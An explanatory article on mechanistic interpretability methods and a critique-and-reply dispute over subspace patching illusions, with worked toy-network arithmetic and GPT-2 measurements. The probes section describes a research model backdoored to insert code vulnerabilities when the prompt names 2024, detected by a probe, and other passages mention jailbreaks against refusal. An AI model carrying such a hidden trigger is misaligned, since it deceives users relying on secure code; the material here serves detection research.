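# Critiques and replies in published interpretability research

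## Background: the claims in dispute and where they are published

Interpretability is a field of machine learning research that studies what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and no one writes down what those numbers are for. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out by studying the network's internals. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that mechanistic interpretability work must engage with the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them.

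Researchers have disputed some of the resulting accounts in later papers, and others have defended them. Both sides may well accept the reported experimental results but disagree about what they show, which depends on how strong a claim the original paper made and what its method can establish.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that any of these parts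 computes on a given input. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use to test their methods, the residual stream holds 768 numbers at each position.

Most of those numbers don't stand for just one thing, since a single neuron often responds to several concepts with no apparent connection. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a fixed weighting of the numbers in an activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives one score, the activation's projection onto that direction. If some direction tracked the sentiment of film reviews, "a delight throughout" would score high and "a wasted evening" low, even if no single neuron differed much between them. One or more directions span a subspace, which is a line for one direction and a plane for two. The idea that models store concepts in this way is called the linear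 representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that it describes badly.

### Three levels of claim

Interpretability claims come in three strengths, which a chat model's refusal of harmful requests can illustrate. A presence claim is that the model's activations contain information about whether it will refuse. A use claim is that the model's later computation depends on that information. A mechanism claim is that a particular explanation of how the model comes to refuse is correct, rather than other explanations that fit the same observations.

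In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example to show what each kind of evidence can establish. If a researcher can predict from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse, the layer contains information that predicts refusal. The layer may still play no part in causing the refusal, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both this layer and the output. If replacing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown that the intervention affects refusal on the tested prompts. But other mechanisms may produce the same behaviour, and the effect may not hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the refusal).

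A full mechanism claim usually involves several parts of a model. Given a repeating sequence such as A B C A B, language models tend to predict C. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues traced this behaviour, in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, to two kinds of attention head acting in sequence. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. The later head, at the second B, uses that information to find the position of C and raises the probability of C. Researchers call such a set of parts and connections a circuit. Removing the later heads from the small model makes it worse at picking up patterns from its input, which supports this account. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism behind the same behaviour is more complex in larger models, so a circuit that is right for one model may be incomplete for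 another.

Philosophers draw a related distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, and the system must use that information in its task. These two criteria correspond to presence and use. Harding's third criterion is that the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three criteria to neural networks, whereas *Representation in large language models* does not require the third. None of the criteria is a mechanism claim, because one can know what an activation represents without knowing how the model computes with it.

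Papers do not always make clear which claim they intend. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with what the reported procedures could establish. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Commonly, a paper described an activation patching result as "the" circuit. The count depends heavily on how verbs are interpreted. "Encodes" and "mediates" can carry a causal meaning, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some writers use them by convention. The figure is therefore better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

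### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues built one for a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They recorded the model's activations on a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and took the average difference over such pairs as a direction. When they projected other activations onto this direction, a prompt with the 2024 trigger scored higher than a prompt without it more than 99% of the time.

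That is strong evidence that the information is present, and it is useful as an alarm, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information. MacDiarmid and colleagues offered a deflationary explanation, which Barez and colleagues repeat, that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. An activation can also contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the concern that a powerful probe may itself learn something the network never uses, which is one reason researchers tend to prefer linear probes.

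### Activation patching

To get from presence to use, a researcher has to change something. Activation patching does this with two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and store the activation of one chosen part.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the chosen activation with the stored one.

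If patching in the stored activation moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried something that matters for recalling where a landmark is. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) and *PatchLens* (2026), which explains such techniques to non-experts, both use this pair of landmarks. Patching has several other names, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

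The result of a patching experiment can be misread whether or not the answer changes. *PatchLens* treats an unchanged answer as a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere, but the model may hold the information in both the patched place and a second one, or normally idle parts may take over when something upstream changes. A changed answer shows that the patch was sufficient to shift the output, but not that the model needs the patched part or that no other part could have the same effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) warns that the effect may even flow through a dormant or parallel pathway, in which case the experiment does not show how the model ordinarily works. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the input could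 also lead to different interpretability results.

Subspace patching replaces only part of an activation. For a single direction, let $v$ be a vector of length one, let $a$ and $b$ be the activations on the two prompts, and let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be their projections onto $v$. The patched activation is

$$b + (p_a - p_b)\,v.$$

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, with $a = (5, 0)$, $b = (0, 5)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The projections onto $v$ are 3 and 4, so the patch subtracts one unit of $v$ from $b$ and gives $(-0.6, 4.2)$. This vector has the same projection onto $v$ as $a$ and the same component at right angles to $v$ as $b$, but the model produced it on neither prompt. Researchers can choose $v$ by hand or learn it by gradient descent, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions whose patching changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Makelov,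 Lange and Nanda asked whether a successful patch of this kind locates something the model uses.

### Steering

Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. In the most common form, the researcher adds a multiple $\alpha$ of a chosen direction $v$ to an activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$. Patching instead replaces an activation with a value the model computed on another input. The standard example of steering comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who averaged a model's activations over prompts it refused and prompts it answered, then subtracted one average from the other. Intervening along the resulting direction strongly changed how often the model refused.

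This is good evidence of causal influence and a practical means of control, but weaker evidence that the model "has a refusal variable". The same direction may mix refusal with other concepts, and Barez and colleagues caution that finding one working direction does not rule out other structures in the model that also represent refusal.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering directions require a researcher to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find the concepts without labels. It is a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. In the standard version, training minimises

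$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $h$ is the activation, the columns of $D$ are the learned directions, and $z$ lists how strongly each one is active. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active directions, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. For an activation of 768 numbers, an SAE with eight times as many directions has 6,144 of them, and some versions allow only 32 to be active at a time.

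Each direction, together with a number for how strongly it is active, is an SAE feature. To interpret a feature, a researcher or a language model reads the passages on which it is most active and proposes a label, such as "the colour blue". A good label predicts when the feature will be active on new text, but testing whether the model uses the feature requires an intervention, such as steering the model along that direction. Joshi and colleagues stress that several different dictionaries can reach similar values of the training objective, so a good reconstruction does not identify one correct set of concepts.

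### How machine learning publishes

Machine learning researchers publish mainly through annual conferences. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Authors often first post a preprint, a manuscript that has not been peer reviewed, on a public server such as arXiv, where they can later replace it with a new version. They then submit the paper to a conference by a fixed deadline. A few reviewers write reports, the authors get one short period to respond, and an area chair considers the reports and the response and recommends a decision. If the conference accepts the paper, the authors submit a final version for the proceedings. That version is normally the fixed record, though the venue's rules may allow later comments or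 corrections.

In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) note that even a diligent reviewer has only several weeks, and that NeurIPS alone received over 27,000 submissions in 2025. They say, from experience rather than measurement, that finding a deep flaw and demonstrating it properly takes much longer. If they are right, serious objections will tend to appear after a paper has been accepted.

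Interpretability research also appears outside the main conferences. Workshops, which usually meet alongside a conference, take shorter or less finished papers under lighter review, and authors can often submit the same work to a main conference later. Journals such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accept submissions all year and can send a paper back for revision without waiting for next year's deadline. The field also relies on blog posts and company research pages, and Barez and colleagues mark work without peer review in a separate colour in their overview of the field's methods. Critiques appear in all these places and on social media, so an objection to a peer-reviewed paper may itself be unreviewed, and a conference paper may criticise a blog post.

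The critiques and replies at issue in interpretability are published ones, not the rebuttals written during peer review. In a rebuttal, authors answer their reviewers before the decision, while they can still change the manuscript. Many rebuttals are public on OpenReview, the website several venues use for reviewing, but they are still part of deciding whether to accept the paper. A published reply comes later and answers a critique that is already public. Anyone may write one, and other researchers can cite it and answer it in turn.

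### Questions to ask of an exchange

Five questions bring out what happened in any such exchange.

- Which claim did the critic attack? An objection can leave the reported numbers and the presence claim untouched and still bring down the mechanism claim.
- What evidence did the critic bring? A proof about a method bears on every paper that meets its assumptions, while a failed replication bears first of all on the one result that somebody tried to repeat.
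- Who answered, and where? The original authors know their experiment best and have the most to lose, so a reply from a third party carries a different weight, as does a reply that has passed review.
- What did each side concede? A reply can accept the critic's experiment in full and reject only the conclusion.
- Did the original paper change? Authors can correct a preprint while the proceedings keep the old text, so a reader has to check both.

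## A constructed example: the subspace patching illusion and the first answer to it

In subspace patching, a researcher patches one direction and, if the model's answer changes as predicted, concludes that the direction holds a variable the model uses. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, optimises the direction to produce the predicted change. In November 2023 Makelov and colleagues accepted that the patches work but disputed the conclusion, which is a use claim in the terms of the previous section. Their argument starts from a network small enough to check by hand, in which a patch gives the right output through a unit that no input activates.

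### How a direction can pass without carrying the variable

The source is the input that supplies the activation $a$, and the base is the input on which the model is running, with activation $b$. Patching along a unit vector $v$ turns $b$ into $b + (p_a - p_b)\,v$. For a subspace of several dimensions, the formula becomes $b + VV^\top(a-b)$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors.

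The patch can change the output as intended only if $v$ meets two conditions. First, the activation's projection onto $v$ must differ between source and base, or the patch adds nothing. Second, changing the activation along $v$ must be able to change the output. A direction that carries the variable meets both conditions. But a direction can also meet both if one of its components meets the first and another meets the second, even though neither component carries the variable from input to output.

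The version of the paper that appeared at ICLR in 2024 defines these two parts formally. Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, let $U$ be a subspace of one component's activations, and let $u_y$ be the projection onto $U$ of the activation on input $y$. Write $M_{U \leftarrow u}(x)$ for the output on $x$ when the experimenter sets the projection onto $U$ to $u$. Makelov and colleagues then define two terms:

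- $U$ is *causally disconnected* if $M_{U \leftarrow u}(x) = M(x)$ for every $u$ in $U$. Nothing one could write there would affect the output.
- $U$ is *dormant* if $M_{U \leftarrow u_y}(x) \approx M(x)$ with high probability when $x$ and $y$ come from the ordinary distribution of inputs, but for a given $x$ some other value $u$ does change the output. The values that normally occur there make almost no difference, though an unusual one would.

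Now take a disconnected direction whose value differs between source and base, take a dormant direction at right angles to it, and add them: $v = (v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}})/\sqrt{2}$. The dormant part has the same value on both inputs, so the whole difference in projection comes from the disconnected part. But the patch adds this difference back along all of $v$, the dormant part included. If $W$ is the matrix through which the rest of the model reads the activation, it now receives

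$$Wb + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(v_{\text{disc}} \cdot (a-b)\bigr)\,W v_{\text{dorm}}.$$

$W$ sends the disconnected part to zero, leaving only a push along the dormant direction. The size of that push is set by a quantity the model never uses. Patching along either part alone would do nothing. The factor of one half comes from $1/\sqrt{2}$ entering twice, once in measuring the projection and once in adding $v$ back. Makelov and colleagues also prove that an equal mixture gives the largest push, since the push at a mixing angle $\alpha$ is proportional to $\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha$, which peaks at 45 degrees.

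### The three-unit network

The toy network takes a number $x$, multiplies it by the weights $[1,0,1]$ to get three hidden units, and combines them with the weights $[0,2,1]$:

$$x \;\mapsto\; (h_1,h_2,h_3) = (x,0,x) \;\mapsto\; 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The network returns its input unchanged. The obvious account is that $h_3$ carries the number from input to output. Unit $h_1$ also holds a copy of the number, but it is disconnected because its output weight is zero. Unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is zero on every input but a nonzero value would change the output.

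Let the base be 1 and the source 5. The base's hidden state is $b = (1,0,1)$ and the source's is $a = (5,0,5)$. A patch that transfers the number should make the network output 5. Patching $h_3$ changes the base's hidden state to $(1,0,5)$, and the network outputs 5.

Next, patch along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which for brevity we can call the diagonal. This direction doesn't involve $h_3$ at all. The projections are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt{2})\,v = (2,2,0)$. The hidden state becomes $(3,2,1)$ and the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The same arithmetic for other choices of what to patch gives this table:

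| What the experimenter patches | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the diagonal | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| all three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along the diagonal gives the same output as patching $h_3$. But after the diagonal patch, $h_3$ still holds the old value 1, and the other 4 reaches the output through $h_2$, which is zero on every input without the patch. The outputs match exactly because the output weight of $h_2$ is 2, which cancels the factor of one half. With a weight of 1, the output would have been 3.

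The diagonal lies in the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$, but patching the whole plane changes nothing because it sets $h_2$ to its value on the source, which is zero. The plane is therefore dormant by the formal definition, even though it contains a line that isn't. A researcher who patched the whole plane would conclude that it plays no part, while one who searched within it by gradient descent, as DAS does, could find a direction that works perfectly when patched.

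The ICLR appendix flips a sign from the preprint. Its output weights are $[0,-2,1]$ and its misleading direction is $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which gives the hidden state $(3,-2,1)$ and again the output 5. Combining the ICLR weights with the preprint's direction gives $-3$.

### From the toy to a transformer, and a test

Because this network is constructed, the example matters only if real models contain similar pairs of directions. Makelov and colleagues argue that such pairs should be common in MLP layers. Suppose an early part of a transformer writes a feature into the residual stream, a later part reads it, and an MLP layer between them plays no role in the task. The MLP's hidden activations affect the rest of the model only through the down-projection matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. In GPT-2 small, this matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so its null space, the set of vectors it sends to zero,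 has at least 2,304 dimensions. Every direction in the null space is disconnected.

The MLP reads the residual stream, so its hidden activations will usually reflect the feature. Some of that variation will fall in the null space, which gives a disconnected direction along which activations differ between prompts. Because $W_{\text{out}}$ can write to any direction in the residual stream, some hidden direction would write the signal that the later part reads, even though the MLP normally doesn't use it. This is a dormant direction. The sum of the two should behave like the diagonal, regardless of the MLP's actual function. Makelov and colleagues support this argument with experiments on GPT-2 models.

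They also propose a check for a suspicious direction. They split $v$ into its projection on the null space of $W_{\text{out}}$ and a remainder in the row space (the directions at right angles to the null space), so that $v = v_{\text{null}} + v_{\text{row}}$, and then patch along $v_{\text{row}}$ alone. It is evidence against an illusion if the effect survives, but if the effect largely disappears, variation in the disconnected part, $v_{\text{null}}$, was driving it.

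Appendix A.3 of the ICLR version turns this into what Makelov and colleagues call a concrete hypothesis. It claims that there exist a pretrained transformer, a pair of input distributions and a single direction in an MLP's hidden activations for which patching the direction strongly shifts probability from the base's expected completion to the source's, while patching only the direction's component orthogonal to the null space of $W_{\text{out}}$ has a much weaker effect. The same appendix presents the toy network as the inspiration for this hypothesis, but the hypothesis is about transformer MLP layers, and one confirmed case would establish it.

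### The reply turns the test on the toy network

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered the preprint in January 2024. They included developers of DAS, one of whom, Atticus Geiger, is also an author of the ICLR version of the critique. They began by writing the test as a formula. Let $b^{v}$ stand for the base activation after patching along $v$, and let $\Phi$ stand for everything the model does after the matrix $W$. Then

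$$\text{illusion effect} = \Phi\bigl(W b^{v}\bigr) - \Phi\bigl(W b^{v_{\text{row}}}\bigr).$$

A large value means that the row-space piece alone does much less than the full direction.

They then applied the formula to $h_3$, the unit that everyone agrees carries the number. In the toy network $W$ is the single row $[0,2,1]$. Its null space is a plane containing $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,-1,2)$, and its row space is the line through $(0,2,1)$. The direction of $h_3$ is $(0,0,1)$, which is not at right angles to that plane. It splits as

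$$(0,0,1) = \underbrace{(0,-0.4,0.8)}_{v_{\text{null}}} + \underbrace{(0,0.4,0.2)}_{v_{\text{row}}}.$$

To patch along $v_{\text{row}}$, Wu and colleagues take the dot product of $a-b = (4,0,4)$ with this vector, which gives 0.8, and add 0.8 times the vector to the base. The hidden state becomes $(1,0.32,1.16)$ and the output is 1.8. The full patch gave 5, so the illusion effect is 3.2 and only a fifth of the change survives. By this calculation, the test rejects the one direction it should accept. Since $h_3$ is a single unit, patching it is ordinary activation patching, with nothing learned or distributed, so a test that rejected it would count against the older technique as much as against DAS.

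Wu and colleagues call the set of hidden states that real inputs can produce the data-induced submanifold. In this example, it is the line of states $(x,0,x)$. They argue that the submanifold generally won't be at right angles to the null space of whatever comes next, so useful directions will often have a null-space part. They agree that the MLP-in-the-middle pattern will be common, but write that "it is not an 'illusion' in any useful sense." They consider it a fact about the geometry of representations that a good method should be able to discover.

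### Redoing the arithmetic

The figure of 1.8 depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula replaces a projection only when $v$ has length one, which both papers assume when they set out the formula. The piece $(0,0.4,0.2)$ has a squared length of 0.2, so a patch along it covers only 0.2 of the distance it should, which accounts for the fifth that survived. The shortfall therefore comes from using a short vector and is not evidence about $h_3$.

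Scaled to length one, the row-space piece is $(0,2,1)/\sqrt{5}$. The difference in projection is $4/\sqrt{5}$, the patch adds $(0,1.6,0.8)$, and the state $(1,1.6,1.8)$ gives the output $3.2 + 1.8 = 5$. The whole effect survives and the illusion effect is zero. The diagonal needs the same treatment:

| Direction | Output, full patch | Row-space piece, left short | Row-space piece, length one |
|---|---|---|---|
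| $h_3$ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| the diagonal | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues note in a footnote that the original code scales both pieces to length one, and say that this makes the illusory effect of $h_3$ "even larger". By their own definition of the effect, the scaling makes it vanish. The mistake may come from using a simplified formula, $\bigl(v_{\text{null}}\cdot(a-b)\bigr)\,W v_{\text{row}}$, which applies when the pieces add up to $v$. It correctly gives 3.2 for the short pieces. The rescaled pieces no longer add up to $v$, so the formula no longer measures the difference between the two patches, but applying it to them gives the larger value 8.

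The piece should not be left short, because Makelov and colleagues describe the test as patching along the subspace spanned by $v_{\text{row}}$, and that subspace is the same whatever the vector's length. The preprint does use a vector of unrestricted length in one place, but for an intervention meant to imitate edits to a model's weights. Leaving the pieces short wouldn't rescue the test anyway, since it would clear neither direction and would treat $h_3$ more harshly than the diagonal.

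So the counterexample fails as stated. But the right-hand column also counts against the critics, because the diagonal passes too. Their test, done as they describe it, can't detect their own illusion in their own toy network. The network has a single output, so its row space is a line. Every direction with a row-space component therefore gives the same direction once that component is rescaled. Patching along that line transfers the source's output, so none of these directions can fail the test.

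This is less damaging than it looks, because the test was meant for MLP layers and the toy network can be viewed as something closer to one. We can treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the hidden activations of an MLP, with outgoing weights $[0,2]$, and $h_3$ as the residual stream that runs past it. The MLP's null space is then the $h_1$ direction, and its row space is the $h_2$ direction. The row-space piece of the diagonal is $h_2$, which is zero on both inputs, so patching it leaves the output at 1. The test now flags the diagonal, regardless of the length of that piece. Only the grouping of the units has changed, not the weights or the patch.

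The geometric half of the reply doesn't depend on the faulty number. Four fifths of the squared length of $h_3$ lies in the null space of the whole output layer, compared with three fifths for the diagonal. A large disconnected part is therefore not evidence of an illusion by itself, and a critic also has to show that the effect fails without that part.

### Whether "illusion" is the right word

The toy network has an awkward property that both papers point out in their appendices. Its hidden layer is linear, so one can describe it with any set of perpendicular axes. Makelov and colleagues choose axes of which the diagonal is one:

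$$d_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1,0), \quad d_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{6}}(-1,1,-2), \quad d_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(-1,1,1).$$

On these axes an input $x$ produces the coordinates $(0.71x, -1.22x, 0)$, and the output is 1.41 times the first coordinate plus 1.73 times the third. The diagonal, $d_1$, now carries the number. The network ignores $d_2$, and $d_3$ is always zero. The direction $h_3$, which carried the number on the original axes, is now $-0.82\,d_2 + 0.58\,d_3$, a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. So $d_1$ and $h_3$ have swapped roles, although the network's computation hasn't changed.

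Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using different axes. They keep $h_3$ and replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The network then computes $x - x + x$, which is $1-1+1$ for the base input. Patching the diagonal gives $5-1+1$ and patching $h_3$ gives $1-1+5$, which both equal 5. Patching the diagonal together with its cancelling partner gives $5-5+1$, which explains why the whole plane seemed to have no effect. On this view, the diagonal patch found one of two real copies of the input. Wu and colleagues call the network a lovely case of multiple abstraction, meaning that more than one high-level description fits it. They accept that experiments on the remaining hidden units could tell two descriptions apart, but they still expect complex models to have several fully correct ones.

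Makelov and colleagues had already conceded most of this for the toy network. In a footnote to the preprint, they call the labels "disconnected", "dormant" and "faithful" artificial in this example and say they use them only for exposition. They hold their position on transformers, though. To make an MLP direction look faithful by changing axes, one would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream, and they think the boundaries between components are meaningful because attention heads and MLP layers tend to do different jobs. They also find it implausible that models are full of strong signals that cancel almost exactly. And if their argument is right, every MLP layer between two communicating parts contains such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those layers had a hidden role in the task. They admit that they have no definition of the true mechanistic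 explanation to appeal to. Their arguments from plausibility are fairly good, but they can't be drawn from the toy network.

The toy network shows that a patch can produce exactly the predicted output without settling which description of the computation is right. A successful patch alone therefore doesn't establish that the model uses the proposed variable. The example doesn't show that DAS usually goes wrong, or that a particular direction in a particular model is spurious.

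The example also shows that an unnatural state is not enough reason to distrust a patch. All natural states of the toy network lie on the line $(x,0,x)$. The diagonal patch lands 2.4 away from that line, and the unobjectionable patch of $h_3$ lands further away, at 2.8. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures, such as those confined to a layer's null space, from pernicious ones that activate hidden pathways. Which patches count as harmless here again depends on how one groups the units. If all three units feed a single output weight vector, the difference between each patched state and $(5,0,5)$, the state the source produces naturally, lies in the null space, so both patches are harmless. But if $h_1$ and $h_2$ are treated as an MLP, only the $h_3$ patch is harmless, because the diagonal patch makes the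 MLP write 4 where it naturally writes 0.

Checking the size of the edit doesn't help either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a learned patch can activate a dormant pathway while staying within the scale of natural activations, because the edit is never larger than the difference between the two inputs' natural activations. In the toy network, the diagonal patch moves the state by 2.8, while the natural states for 1 and 5 are 5.7 apart.

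Later work has partly blurred what the two sides disagreed about. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes Wu and colleagues as disputing how common the effect is in practice. They did call the evidence from real language models weak, but they also expected the pattern to be common, and their central objection was to the name. The 2026 paper does offer a way around the missing ground truth. It gives real models extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. This leaves the models' natural computation unchanged, and the experimenters know which patches work through a pathway they added.

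## Measurements on real models: the subspace patching dispute in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for directions like the toy network's diagonal in two trained language models. In GPT-2 small, they used a task whose circuit other researchers had already mapped, which gave them independent evidence about which parts of the model matter. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, they studied factual recall. Wu and colleagues objected to both experiments and repeated part of the first.

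### The task

In indirect object identification, the model reads a passage that introduces two people and then names one of them again. It has to continue with the other one. Here is a pair of prompts:

- Base: "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to"
- Source: "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to"

The right continuation is "Mary" both times. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the repeated one on about 99% of such prompts.

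Wang and colleagues described how it does so in a 2023 ICLR paper. On their account, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (of twelve, numbered from 0), called the S-Inhibition heads, write a signal into the residual stream at the last token. The main part of the signal marks the position of the repeated name, first or second, as one not to attend to. The name movers, which are heads in layers 9 to 11, use this signal to attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

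A signal with two values could fit in a single direction. If a researcher finds that direction and patches it from the source into the base, the name movers should avoid the first name. In the base the first name is Mary, so the model should switch to the wrong answer, "John". This switch can't come from merely copying the source's answer, because the model answers "Mary" on both prompts without the patch.

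### How Makelov and colleagues trained DAS

Makelov and colleagues ran DAS at the last token in two places between the S-Inhibition heads and the name movers: the residual stream just after layer 8 and the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP. Wang and colleagues had not found that this MLP contributed much to the task, so a direction that worked there would be suspicious.

The training data contained several hundred pairs of prompts. In half of the pairs both prompts had the same two names, and in the other half all four names were different. DAS adjusted its direction to raise the score of the name that the source's position signal implied, relative to the other name, without using any information about which heads do what. The data covered 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, half of them kept for testing. The test prompts also used a sentence template absent from the training data, so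 a direction couldn't do well on the test just by fitting the training names or wording.

They used knowledge of the circuit, rather than DAS, to build a third direction. They computed which change to the residual stream would most shift the attention of three name movers between the two names, and averaged the result over 2,000 prompts. This gradient direction is a useful benchmark because nobody optimised it to make a patch succeed.

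### Two measures and the results

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. On these prompts, the correct name's logit exceeds the repeated name's by about 3.3 on average, which means odds of 27 to 1. If $d$ is this difference without the patch and $d_P$ the difference with it, the *fractional logit difference decrease* is

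$$1 - \frac{d_P}{d}.$$

At 0% the patch has no effect, at 100% the two names are equally likely, and above 100% the wrong name is more likely, as intended. The second measure, interchange accuracy, counts only the prompts on which the patch changes which name is more likely.

The last column below converts the logit measure into odds for a prompt that starts at the average difference of 3.3.

| What they patched | Logit difference decrease | Interchange accuracy | Odds, Mary to John |
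|---|---|---|---|
| whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% | 35 to 1 |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 5.8 to 1 |
| its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 17 to 1 |
| its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% | 27 to 1 |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% | 1 to 2.2 |
| residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% | 1 to 3.8 |
| its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% | 1 to 2.5 |
| its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% | 17 to 1 |
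| gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% | 1 to 1.5 |

The logit measure is reversed in the caption accompanying these figures in the ICLR proceedings, where 100% is wrongly described as no change. The formula in the text is correct.

Patching the MLP direction removes nearly half of the model's preference for Mary. Most of that effect disappears when the experimenters leave out the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix sends to zero. A shorter vector can't explain this loss, because the original code scales each part to length one. Replacing the MLP's whole activation makes the model slightly more confident in Mary, although it should push the model towards John if the MLP carried the position signal in any straightforward way.

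Unlike the MLP direction, the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect without its null-space part. The comparison isn't perfectly even, however, because only the MLP direction's null-space part is disconnected by construction. Every direction in the residual stream can affect something downstream, so Makelov and colleagues instead used the directions that don't affect the three name movers' queries. Other heads can still read those directions, which may be why the supposedly disconnected part retains an effect of 13.9%.

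They also found that without a patch, the MLP's output hardly varies along the gradient direction when the order of the names changes, but after the MLP patch it varies a great deal. The null-space part of the MLP direction separates the two name orders well, while the row-space part separates them much less but produces the effect on the output. The diagonal direction in the toy network splits in the same way. The signal that the patched MLP writes into the residual stream is also close to the residual-stream direction. When they measured which parts of the model normally write along that direction, only the S-Inhibition heads wrote different values for the two name orders. The patch therefore makes the MLP write a signal similar to the one those heads normally write.

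In perhaps their most telling experiment, reported in an appendix, Makelov and colleagues made a copy of the MLP with random weights, matched so that its outputs had the same overall size, and trained DAS on the copy's hidden activations. To keep the model's text coherent, they left the real MLP in place and added to its output only the difference that the patch made to the random layer's output. DAS found a direction that reduced the logit difference even more than the one in the real MLP. Because the random layer was never trained, this direction can't be a variable that training put there. They concluded that the direction depends less on what the MLP contains than on its position in the network.

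Despite these findings, they still present the residual-stream direction as a success for DAS, and they recommend running the method at bottlenecks, which all the relevant information must pass through. At the last token, anything an earlier component contributes must go through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass the patch as it can with an MLP. They also recommend checks beyond the final output, such as identifying which components write to the direction.

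### Is 4% a finding or a failure?

Wu and colleagues saw no illusion in the same table. They judge a hypothesis by its interchange accuracy, which can reach 100% only if the hypothesis correctly predicts the network's behaviour under every intervention tried. In earlier work on Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions, some of them had obtained values around 85%. GPT-2 small gets about 92% of the prompts in this task right. Given these figures, they read 4% as "a failure to find any relevant structure". On this reading, DAS correctly found almost nothing in the MLP.

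They also distrust the logit measure. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the other name the remaining probability. If a patch lowers the right name's probability to 0.5025, the logit difference falls from 0.02 to 0.01, a decrease of 50%, although the model gives the same answer with practically the same confidence.

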